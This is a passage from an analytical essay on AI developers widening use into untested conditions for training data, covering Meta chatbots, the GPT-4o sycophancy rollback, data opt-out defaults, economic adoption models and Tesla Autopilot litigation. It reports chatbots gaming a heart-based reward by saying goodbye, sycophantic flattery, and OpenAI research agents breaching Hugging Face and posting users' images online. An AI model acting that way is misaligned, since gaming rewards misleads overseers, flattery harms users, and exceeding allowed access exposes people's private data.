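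The chatbots also said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 percent in the moderate version and 2.8 percent in the aggressive version. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

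Here the live test did not expose the hack, because the aggressive chatbot scored best of the three on the measure Meta was trying to improve. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting words. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a pleasant reply can easily differ from a helpful one. When someone said they were unhappy, the reward model scored an encouraging message with a list of resources higher than a reply that asked what was wrong. The encouraging message may sometimes be the better answer, but a heart doesn't show whether it helped.

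### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related fault in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update to the general public on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

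OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

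A modest change in the weights can change which reply training favors, even when the scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings get 30 percent of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give the weights or measure how much the ratings contributed.

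Before release, evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers did say that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

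Public use did reveal the problem quickly. After two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. This partly supports Cursor's argument that real users make faults easier to catch. But users in the smaller test had helped to get the update approved, and OpenAI corrected the problem only after the update had reached all its users.

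The form of the feedback may explain some of this difference. OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up rates one reply. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic answer at the time but regret the decision months later, which the rating would not record.

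OpenAI also found that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much of a year earlier. The release tests didn't cover this use well, and users didn't need anyone at OpenAI to approve it. The company said it would make this use a more meaningful part of its safety work.

OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would announce small updates. It had released this one without much explanation because it expected the effects to be subtle. These changes reduce how much user ratings influence release decisions. OpenAI still uses ratings as training data, but said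 it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Whose sessions become training data

Most of this data comes from people with individual accounts. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on consumers' ChatGPT data unless they opt out, but excludes business data unless an administrator opts in.

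GitHub's default also depends on the plan. It uses interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train AI models unless the user opts out, so paying for an individual plan doesn't exclude a programmer's data. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that people who had already opted out keep that setting. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside companies that supply AI models.

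Anthropic's 2025 terms cover Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions from those accounts. They don't apply to its products for businesses, governments and schools, or to software that uses Claude through Anthropic's API. Anthropic told existing users to choose a training setting by October 8, 2025. After that date, anyone who hadn't chosen had to do so to keep using Claude. The company described this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allows Anthropic to train on conversations unless the user turns the setting off. Wheeler also notes that Anthropic may still process some content after a user opts out.

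Deleting a Claude conversation keeps it out of future training. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their conversations for five years, which it says helps with model development and safety. A training cycle like Cursor's would gain little from a five-year archive because it needs users' responses to the current model. Old conversations could still be useful for other kinds of training, or for recognizing forms of abuse that recur over years.

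Because of these defaults, the incentive to expand use in order to collect training data should be strongest in consumer products. A developer that lets consumers use an agent for a new kind of work can usually train on the resulting sessions unless they object. If the developer opens the same work to a large company, it may earn more money but by default gets no training data. Consumers are also less likely to have a lawyer or security team read the terms. Some incentive remains for business products, because the developer may still learn about faults and demand from them, and can try to persuade administrators to opt in.

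### The images that left OpenAI's training data

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had put some of this stored data on the internet. The company was already reviewing its agents' past activity after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, that July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models resorting to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and mainly to a research model the company had never released.

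*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by September 25 the review had found that agents in OpenAI's research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services while using them. Most of the data did not come from users, but the review had found 53 instances in which agents posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, so strangers were less likely to find the images, but anyone with a link could open them. OpenAI said it had worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

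The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that 53 instances could mean 53 images, or 53 users with several images each. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) refers to links to 53 images, posted without the company's knowledge. OpenAI did not say whether the images showed real people. The Brussels Times writes that the users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. With an opt-out default, a company can count users as having agreed even if they never looked at the setting.

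*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the images on its servers to train its models, and that its research agents apparently got them from the training data. The agents could not have taken the images from there if OpenAI had not collected them for training. Opting out of training would have protected a user from this leak, and business customers were not at risk unless an administrator had opted in.

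The collected images ended up online only because the agents had access to both the data and outside services, and because OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop the transfer. OpenAI could have collected the same images and stored them where no experimental agent with internet access could reach them. The company says the transfers happened before it introduced the safeguards described in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. It has since tested its systems against data theft and added monitoring.

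According to The Brussels Times, OpenAI had also tried to make the images anonymous by passing them through a filter that was supposed to break the link to the original owner. Such a filter can remove an account name, but a photograph may still show a face, a street or a letter with an address on it.

Fifty-three cases is a small number for a service of ChatGPT's size, though OpenAI was still working backward through its records month by month and expected the investigation to take months. The leak differs from the risk of using a system outside the conditions it was tested in, because it could have affected even someone who had used ChatGPT only for well-tested tasks. The affected users had not asked the research agents to do anything. The risk lasts as long as the company stores the data, so it may continue after a user stops using the app.

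## When the value of data outweighs the developer's share of the harm

When a developer permits an untested use, it receives the revenue and the data but usually pays for only part of any harm. A small model shows when the data changes the decision. Let r be the revenue from the use after running costs, v the value of the data to the developer, h the expected harm, and s the share of that harm the developer pays for. Permitting the use is profitable if

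r + v > s × h

Society counts the same benefits but all of the harm, so it gains only if r + v is greater than h.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let its coding agent work on hospital software. For every 1,000 uses, customers pay $200, the data is worth $150 and the expected harm is $1,000, of which the developer pays $300. These figures are invented. Without the data, the developer would lose $100 and would have no reason to permit the use. With the data, it gains $50. Society gets $350 in benefits and $1,000 in harm, a loss of $650. (This treats the price as the full benefit to customers. If the service is worth more to them than they pay, society loses less.)

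With the value of the data included, the use is profitable unless the developer bears more than 35 percent of the harm. On revenue alone, the limit would be 20 percent. The data therefore changes the decision only if the developer's share is between 20 and 35 percent.

Now suppose the data also reveals a fault that would have caused $800 of harm to other people later, and the developer fixes it. Society's loss of $650 becomes a gain of $150. If the developer would have paid none of the later harm, its own gain is still $50. If it would have paid 30 percent, it gains another $240. The developer permits the use in every case, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether the use is good for society. They would need to know whether the data prevents more than $650 of later harm, which it can do only if the developer looks for faults and fixes them.

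### What data is worth and who pays for harm

OpenAI offers free tokens to some business customers that opt in to sharing data from its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes an offer to eligible organizations of up to one million free tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. Customers in lower usage tiers get a quarter of those amounts. OpenAI's usage dashboard labels the free tokens a "data sharing incentive tier".

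This suggests that OpenAI values the data, but it doesn't show precisely how much, because free tokens cost OpenAI less than their list price and may also attract customers. The offer is no more generous for unusual uses, and it excludes tool use, which is much of what agents do, so it provides no direct evidence that OpenAI pays more for data from untested conditions.

There is better evidence that developers try to keep their share of the harm low. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 generative AI tools. A substantial majority rule out negligence claims against the provider, cap damages and exclude whole categories of loss. Some terms were friendlier to users than usual. For example, about 51 percent required arbitration, compared with 66 percent in an earlier survey of online terms across many industries. Courts may refuse to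 enforce some of these clauses, but the paper cites research showing that unenforceable terms can still discourage people from making claims.

Business customers don't necessarily get much more protection. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17 percent of AI contracts in one study included a warranty that the product would comply with its documentation, compared with 42 percent of contracts for online software in general.

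A pedestrian or patient who never accepted the terms can still sue, but must connect the injury to the system. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. A crash report identifies the vehicle, whereas a security hole in hospital software may go unnoticed for months and have several possible causes. The developer's share of the harm could therefore be much lower for the coding agent than for a car, even under the same liability law.

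### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt a technology whose harms are still uncertain. The right pace depends largely on whether society learns about those harms *by waiting*, as time passes at a fixed level of use, or *by doing*, as people use the technology more.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's risks by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful in many sectors, which they call a disaster. Some sectors already using it would then be unable to switch back, and the damage would grow with the technology's capabilities.

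Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, however few sectors use it. If the initial probability of a disaster is µ₀ and disasters arrive at a rate of λ per year, the probability that one is still to come after t uneventful years is

µ(t) = µ₀e^(−λt) / (µ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − µ₀)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial probability of a disaster, µ₀, is 20 percent, and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, the best course is to start in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and take about 40 years to reach full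 adoption. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a disaster would do more damage. They acknowledge that the true values of these parameters are highly uncertain.

Companies in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax equal to the expected damage that each company doesn't bear would correct both problems. In the invented example, a tax of $700 per 1,000 uses would turn the developer's gain of $50 into a loss of $650, the same as society's.

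But the tax would also stop the use when the data prevents $800 of later harm, and society would miss a gain of $150. This can't happen in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where nobody learns about the technology's harms by using it. They assume this mostly for simplicity, and accept that in practice early adoption could help people learn or could increase the risk.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes learning by doing. A planner acting for society decides how much AI use to allow in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the fraction of full use allowed, so the planner has a 50% chance of discovering it by allowing half and no chance by allowing none.

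Suppose the planner allows full use and can stop it if harm appears. The expected value is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

where µ is the probability that the technology is harmful and δ is the weight on the second period. Take b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and µ = 35 percent. The first period produces an expected loss of 0.05, so a planner who ignored learning would refuse. But the second period adds 0.585, because the planner continues only if the technology has proved harmless. Full use is worthwhile as long as µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 49 percent here. Without learning, the limit would be 33 percent. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoff formula.)

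If the planner can't reduce use later, full adoption has an expected value of −0.095. With these figures, the best choice is to allow about 46 percent of use at first and expand if no harm appears, which has an expected value of about 0.09. If the probability of harm is only 25 percent, a planner who ignored learning would adopt fully at once, but the best choice is to begin at about 78 percent. The table gives Gans's general results for how learning changes early adoption. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt even without learning, and a pessimistic planner is one who wouldn't.

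| How harm comes to light | If use can be scaled back | If use cannot be scaled back |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt sooner | Optimist adopts more slowly; pessimist may adopt sooner |
| Through time or laboratory work | No change | Optimist adopts more slowly; pessimist makes no change |

In an article for general readers, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments, rather than unrestricted release, to find harms while it's still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest that trying a technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile if use helps people learn, so their practical advice is closer to Gans's than their model is to his.

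### What would settle the dispute

The case for early use is stronger if laboratory tests would miss the harm. Gans argues that testing before release suits drugs and building materials better than products that change how people behave. He writes that AI in schools could demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but that over the longer term it allows new and personalized ways to learn. A laboratory test might pick up only the first effect and so delay a product that isn't harmful. A test of a social media algorithm could instead miss harm, because the algorithm's broader effects on behavior may appear only after release. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to remove language models even after finding that they harm learning. If so, even a planner in Gans's model who expects the technology to be worthwhile has a reason to introduce it gradually.

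The speed at which evidence accumulates also matters. In Gans's model, a tenth of the use gives a tenth of the chance of discovering harm. A small trial can be much more likely than that to detect ordinary faults. If a harmful system fails once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent and easy to see, 300 uses have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one. But if the system fails once in a million uses, the same chance requires about three million uses. Learning by doing is therefore a better reason for wide use when failures are rare, or when harm appears only once many people use the product.

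Some harms become visible only after both wide use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give the example of a side effect that appears only after enough time has passed. Their model combines learning from use with learning over time, and it supports a limit on how fast use can grow, which regulators adjust as evidence arrives.

A developer's ability to switch a product off doesn't make its release reversible, because switching it off prevents only future harm. A developer can withdraw the coding agent from hospital software within minutes but may be unable to restore lost patient records. Gans's model accounts for this by still counting damage from the first period after the planner stops the use.

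Finally, someone has to see the evidence and act on it. Gans's planner does both and cares about all the harm, but in practice the developer holds the log and bears only part of the harm. Gans acknowledges that his model includes no companies, and cites Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who found that private incentives to learn about AI harms are generally weaker than social ones. A later version of their work, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes that regulators decide whether a system can be released immediately or must first undergo restricted testing. The argument for learning by doing therefore supports a developer's decision to expand use only if the developer searches its data for harm and is willing to stop.

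### Why a pilot may teach enough

Acemoglu and Lensman treat each sector as either using the technology or not. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, adds a third option, a limited pilot, for a company considering an AI system while the technology is improving quickly. Full deployment earns money immediately, but the installed system may benefit only partly from later improvements. Waiting avoids that problem but teaches the company nothing about using AI in its own work. A pilot costs money and earns nothing at first, but it builds skills that make a later deployment more valuable, and the company can abandon the pilot.

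The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the present value of the extra profit those skills are expected to bring. In one of Tewari's illustrations, where an installed system captures 20 percent of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the system captures 80 percent, immediate deployment becomes the best choice, at 0.358.

The result also depends on where the company learns most. Tewari assumes that a pilot adds 0.4 to the company's capability and full deployment only 0.2. If deployment also added 0.4, it would be worth 0.122 in the first case and narrowly beat the pilot. A developer that says it needs general release for the data is in effect claiming that it would learn much more from release than from a pilot. Tewari's numbers are illustrative, so they aren't evidence for or against that claim. The company in his model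 is also a customer rather than a developer, and the model leaves out harm to third parties. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI.

Because third parties bear some of the harm, a pilot can be better for society than a full release but worse for the developer. Suppose that in the invented example the first 100 uses reveal the fault that would later cause $800 of harm, and the developer pauses until it has fixed the fault. If revenue, data value and immediate harm all fall to a tenth, society gains $20 + $15 + $800 − $100 = $735, compared with $150 from all 1,000 uses. But if the developer would have borne none of the later harm, it gains only $5 from the pilot and $50 from all 1,000 uses. It would therefore choose the larger release, even though the extra 900 uses add nothing to safety.

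### Competition for customers and their data

Competition can make data more valuable to a developer than it is to society. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two companies that improve their products by learning from customers. Each is willing to lose money on customers today if winning them raises its later profits by more than the loss. For example, a company that expects later profits of $100 million if it wins this year's customers and $40 million if it doesn't can afford to lose up to $60 million this year to win them.

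Part of that gap comes from keeping the customers' data away from the rival, which benefits the company but doesn't necessarily improve anyone's product. If $60 of the $150 data value in the invented example were profit taken from a rival in this way, society would lose $710 rather than $650.

Hagiu and Wright find that competition of this kind can still work well. In their baseline model, the company that creates more total value wins, even though both may sell below cost. But the model doesn't include harm to people outside the sale. When companies learn from all their customers together, the result also depends on whether they can set prices freely. If both products had to be free, customers would choose whichever was better today and ignore how much each could improve. Free chatbots come closer to this case. A developer that can't lower its price further may try to attract users by permitting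 more uses instead, but Hagiu and Wright don't examine this possibility.

More data doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. A newcomer can overtake an established company if it learns faster or keeps improving for longer. Hagiu and Wright also consider an S-shaped learning curve, where data adds little value until the company has a minimum amount, then a lot, then little again. A developer whose product has stopped improving in familiar uses could therefore have a strong reason to expand into a new kind of use, where it may be near the start of another curve.

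A rule that makes the leading company share its data would reduce the reward for getting it first. Hagiu and Wright find that this can hurt consumers, because a company expecting to receive its rival's data has less reason to offer low prices now. Total welfare doesn't fall in their model, and it rises if sharing might allow the newcomer to win. A smaller reward could also help by making companies less eager to expand into untested uses.

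Competition can also lead a developer to expand use when the data has no value. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose that refusing to support hospital software would cost the developer $150 in other business. The developer would then permit the use even without the data, because losing $100 is better than losing $150. With the data, it would permit the use until its share of the harm reached 50 percent rather than 35 percent. Competition alone is enough to cause the expansion in this case, so it would be wrong to blame data collection.

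### What pushes back

Failures can also be bad for business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. An agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The businesses can pay for extra safety training themselves or pay the supplier to provide it. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because a business with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals.

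However, the supplier may invest too little because its fees return only part of the benefit. In Tsoy's main model, accidents do not directly damage the supplier's reputation or make it liable. A developer that sells under its own name has more to lose from accidents. Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not to catastrophes. The businesses count harm only to the extent that it costs them money.

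Liability raises the developer's share of the harm directly. In the invented example, raising it from 30 to 36 percent would be enough to stop the use. But like the tax, this increase would stop the use even when the data prevents $800 of later harm to others. Liability may also discourage useful products. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. This is one reason to combine liability with required testing, which can produce safety information with less exposure.

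If customers leave after a failure, the developer loses their revenue and future data. If failures cost the developer more than $50 in lost future profit per 1,000 uses, the hospital work is no longer profitable. But customers have to notice the failure first, and some of the worst software faults are hard to see. Customers may also find it hard to leave. Hagiu and Wright show that a product that learns each customer's preferences, such as a smart thermostat, becomes harder to replace the longer someone uses it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar effect for businesses, which learn to adapt one developer's model more cheaply and so have a reason to stay with it. Injured bystanders who aren't customers have no business to withdraw.

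Data from failed uses may also be worth less than the developer expects. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes good user feedback as scarce and fragmentary, and notes that only a minority of messages in a large collection of chatbot conversations contained explicit corrections. Liu and colleagues found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. But when a strong model used that feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer, the result wasn't necessarily better than what the strong model wrote from scratch. In such cases, a developer that already has the strong model may learn little from the failed conversation. Developers can also undervalue the data if they rely on automatic judges like those Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested.

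In the invented example, the developer loses money if the data from 1,000 uses is worth less than $100. But it has to decide before it knows what the data will be worth. If it expects $150 and gets $40, it loses $60, and the people harmed have already borne their share of the harm.

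## Driver assistance outside the roads it was designed for

Tesla has the longest public record of letting customers use a system outside its intended conditions and learning from what happens. Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. Engineers class it as Level 2 automation, which means the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let them turn it on almost anywhere with clear lane markings.

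### The Williston crash

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was traveling at 74 miles per hour near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes but can't make rules, examined the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Neither Autopilot nor the emergency brakes reacted to the truck, according to the report, because Tesla had not designed them to detect crossing traffic. That limitation matters less on a highway with ramps, where no side roads cross, but the road near Williston had intersections as well as a median.

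Tesla's software could already distinguish between types of road. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on a two-lane road with no divider. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 miles per hour above the speed limit. It classed the road where the crash happened as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 miles per hour. Tesla used the type of road to set a maximum speed, but not to decide whether Autopilot should work.

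Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings, and each time he touched the wheel soon enough to keep the system running.

The NTSB blamed the truck driver, who failed to give way, and the car's driver, who relied too heavily on Autopilot. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car's driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. In Recommendation H-17-41, it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that would limit Level 2 systems to their intended conditions. A companion recommendation asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so.

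### How Tesla and NHTSA answered

Tesla updated its fleet's software in September 2016, a year before the NTSB adopted its report. The new version warned drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel. After three warnings, it turned off the steering feature for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The timing of the warnings now depended partly on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Tesla did not respond to the NTSB's report, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

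NHTSA (2020) declined to develop the verification method. It reasoned that a system's intended conditions include speed, weather, lighting, traffic and type of road, and that carmakers' systems differ widely and change with each update. US law requires safety standards to be objective and practicable, and NHTSA saw no practical way for a single method to cover every system and condition. It also argued that Level 2 systems rely on an attentive driver to manage these conditions. In the same letter, it told the NTSB that it had not found that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted.

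These objections are strong against a general test but weaker against a limit on road type alone, since Tesla's software already classified roads. However, NHTSA pointed out that a system locked to mapped roads would be hard to test on a closed track. The argument about attentive drivers also assumes that people can monitor automation well, which the NTSB had questioned, citing research that they do it poorly. Williston was one example. Another came in 2019, when a Tesla driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, after his car went under a truck that had failed to give way. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to its intended conditions among the contributing causes.

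NHTSA later investigated Autopilot and concluded that drivers stopped paying attention because the system did so much of the driving and had such weak controls on its use. Tesla began a recall in December 2023 in response to the preliminary findings, but still didn't restrict Autopilot to particular roads. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the recall.

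### From a drive to a training example

The car in the Williston crash recorded its speed, steering angle, pedal positions and distance from the vehicle ahead on a memory card, and uploaded the data to Tesla from time to time. The card also held camera images. The NTSB had to rely on Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret the driving data.

Most driving is uneventful, so a carmaker needs a way to select the useful parts. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described Tesla's method at a company event in April 2019. In one example, the software treated a bicycle on the back of a car as a separate object. Engineers had the fleet search for similar images using a *trigger*, a condition that makes a car save and upload what it has just recorded. People labeled the images correctly, and Tesla retrained the network on them. Some recordings don't need people to label them, because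 the later footage shows what happened. To train the network to predict when a neighboring car will move into the lane, Tesla can find a recording where one did and rewind it by a few seconds. A driver who takes over from Autopilot can also set off a trigger.

Much of this data doesn't require Autopilot to be driving. A car can photograph a bicycle rack while a person steers, and Tesla can run new software in shadow mode, meaning in the background without controlling the car. If Tesla restricted Autopilot to certain roads, it would still get footage from all other roads, but it would lose the on-policy data from them, which shows how Autopilot behaves there, what situations its mistakes lead to and when drivers step in. As Ross and colleagues showed with DAgger, a developer can't get this data by watching an expert drive.

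### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. The road has two lanes and no divider, and pedestrians often use it. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

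Tesla's records showed that this driver often misused Autopilot. In the three months he had owned the car, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned it on again. The court's order lists it as undisputed that Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Collecting this kind of safety information could justify wider use, but Tesla didn't act on it.

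Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued the car was defective because Autopilot operated on a road outside its operational design domain, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and failed to brake for obstacles the car had detected. They also claimed Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator, had his hands on the wheel and wasn't looking at the road. It said that only one 2019 model, the Cadillac CT6, used *geofencing*, which limits driver assistance to approved roads. More than 70 models offered driver assistance at the time. Tesla also said that the car had detected the parked Tahoe only in shadow mode, which could not apply the brakes.

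The plaintiffs' experts conceded that disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have looked for his phone anyway. One of them, Mary Cummings, argued that he had become complacent because he expected the car to cope. Drivers can override these systems. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in a later fatal crash in Texas had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator.

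In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* interprets the verdict as supporting both the argument about unrestricted roads and the one about inattentive drivers. But the jury heard several theories together, so the verdict doesn't show that jurors would have found the car defective based on the argument about roads alone.

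Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.6 million. Tesla would therefore pay almost twice the value of the whole harm, which the jury put at about $129 million, although the jury found Tesla only one-third responsible. In the model of the developer's decision, *s* would be about 1.9 for this crash rather than 0.33.

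Few crashes lead to such a result. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and Marquette Law School notes that in most states a driver found 67 percent responsible would collect nothing. The expected value of *s* across all crashes could therefore be far below 1, even after this verdict.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at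 least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. With that limit, Tesla would pay about $170 million, still more than the jury's valuation of the full harm. A business coalition also filed a brief for Tesla that day, objecting to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

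The case also showed how hard it can be for outsiders to get a developer's records. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for violations she called "willful", Electrek reports.

### Ten billion supervised miles

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD), also drives on city streets. It is still a Level 2 system, so the owner must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. With FSD, Tesla has widened the conditions the system is meant for, so city driving no longer counts as misuse. The remaining question is whether anyone has validated FSD for all the streets where customers use it.

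By early May 2026, customers had driven more than 10.03 billion miles with FSD, including more than 3.7 billion in cities, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*. The total had been just over 7 billion in early January. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the daily distance roughly doubled over the same period, from 14 million to 29 million miles. At the higher rate, the fleet will encounter a once-in-100-million-mile event about every three and a half days.

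In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that cars would need "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" before they could safely drive without supervision. His earlier figure was 6 billion. Carscoops and Electrek both measured Tesla's progress by miles driven with FSD, but Musk may not have meant those miles. A mile driven with FSD becomes training data only if Tesla uploads and uses the recording, and training data can also come from people driving without FSD. If only city miles counted, Tesla had little more than a third of the 10 billion in May. On any of these readings, Musk was presenting customers' driving as an input to a future product, but he did not argue that Tesla should open more roads to collect the data.

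Tesla has also relaxed its demands on drivers. Two days before the crash in Key Largo, Musk said that the car would need to detect hands on the wheel for perhaps another six months, and that monitoring drivers wouldn't help much once the system was far more reliable than a person. Tesla has since relied more on a camera that watches the driver's face. In December 2025, Musk wrote on X that the latest version of FSD would allow texting at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. All Level 2 automation depends on the driver watching the road, and a driver who looks at a phone no longer meets that condition, even on a familiar highway.

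By July 2026, NHTSA had upgraded its investigation of FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek describes this as one step short of a forced recall.

### The driverless service

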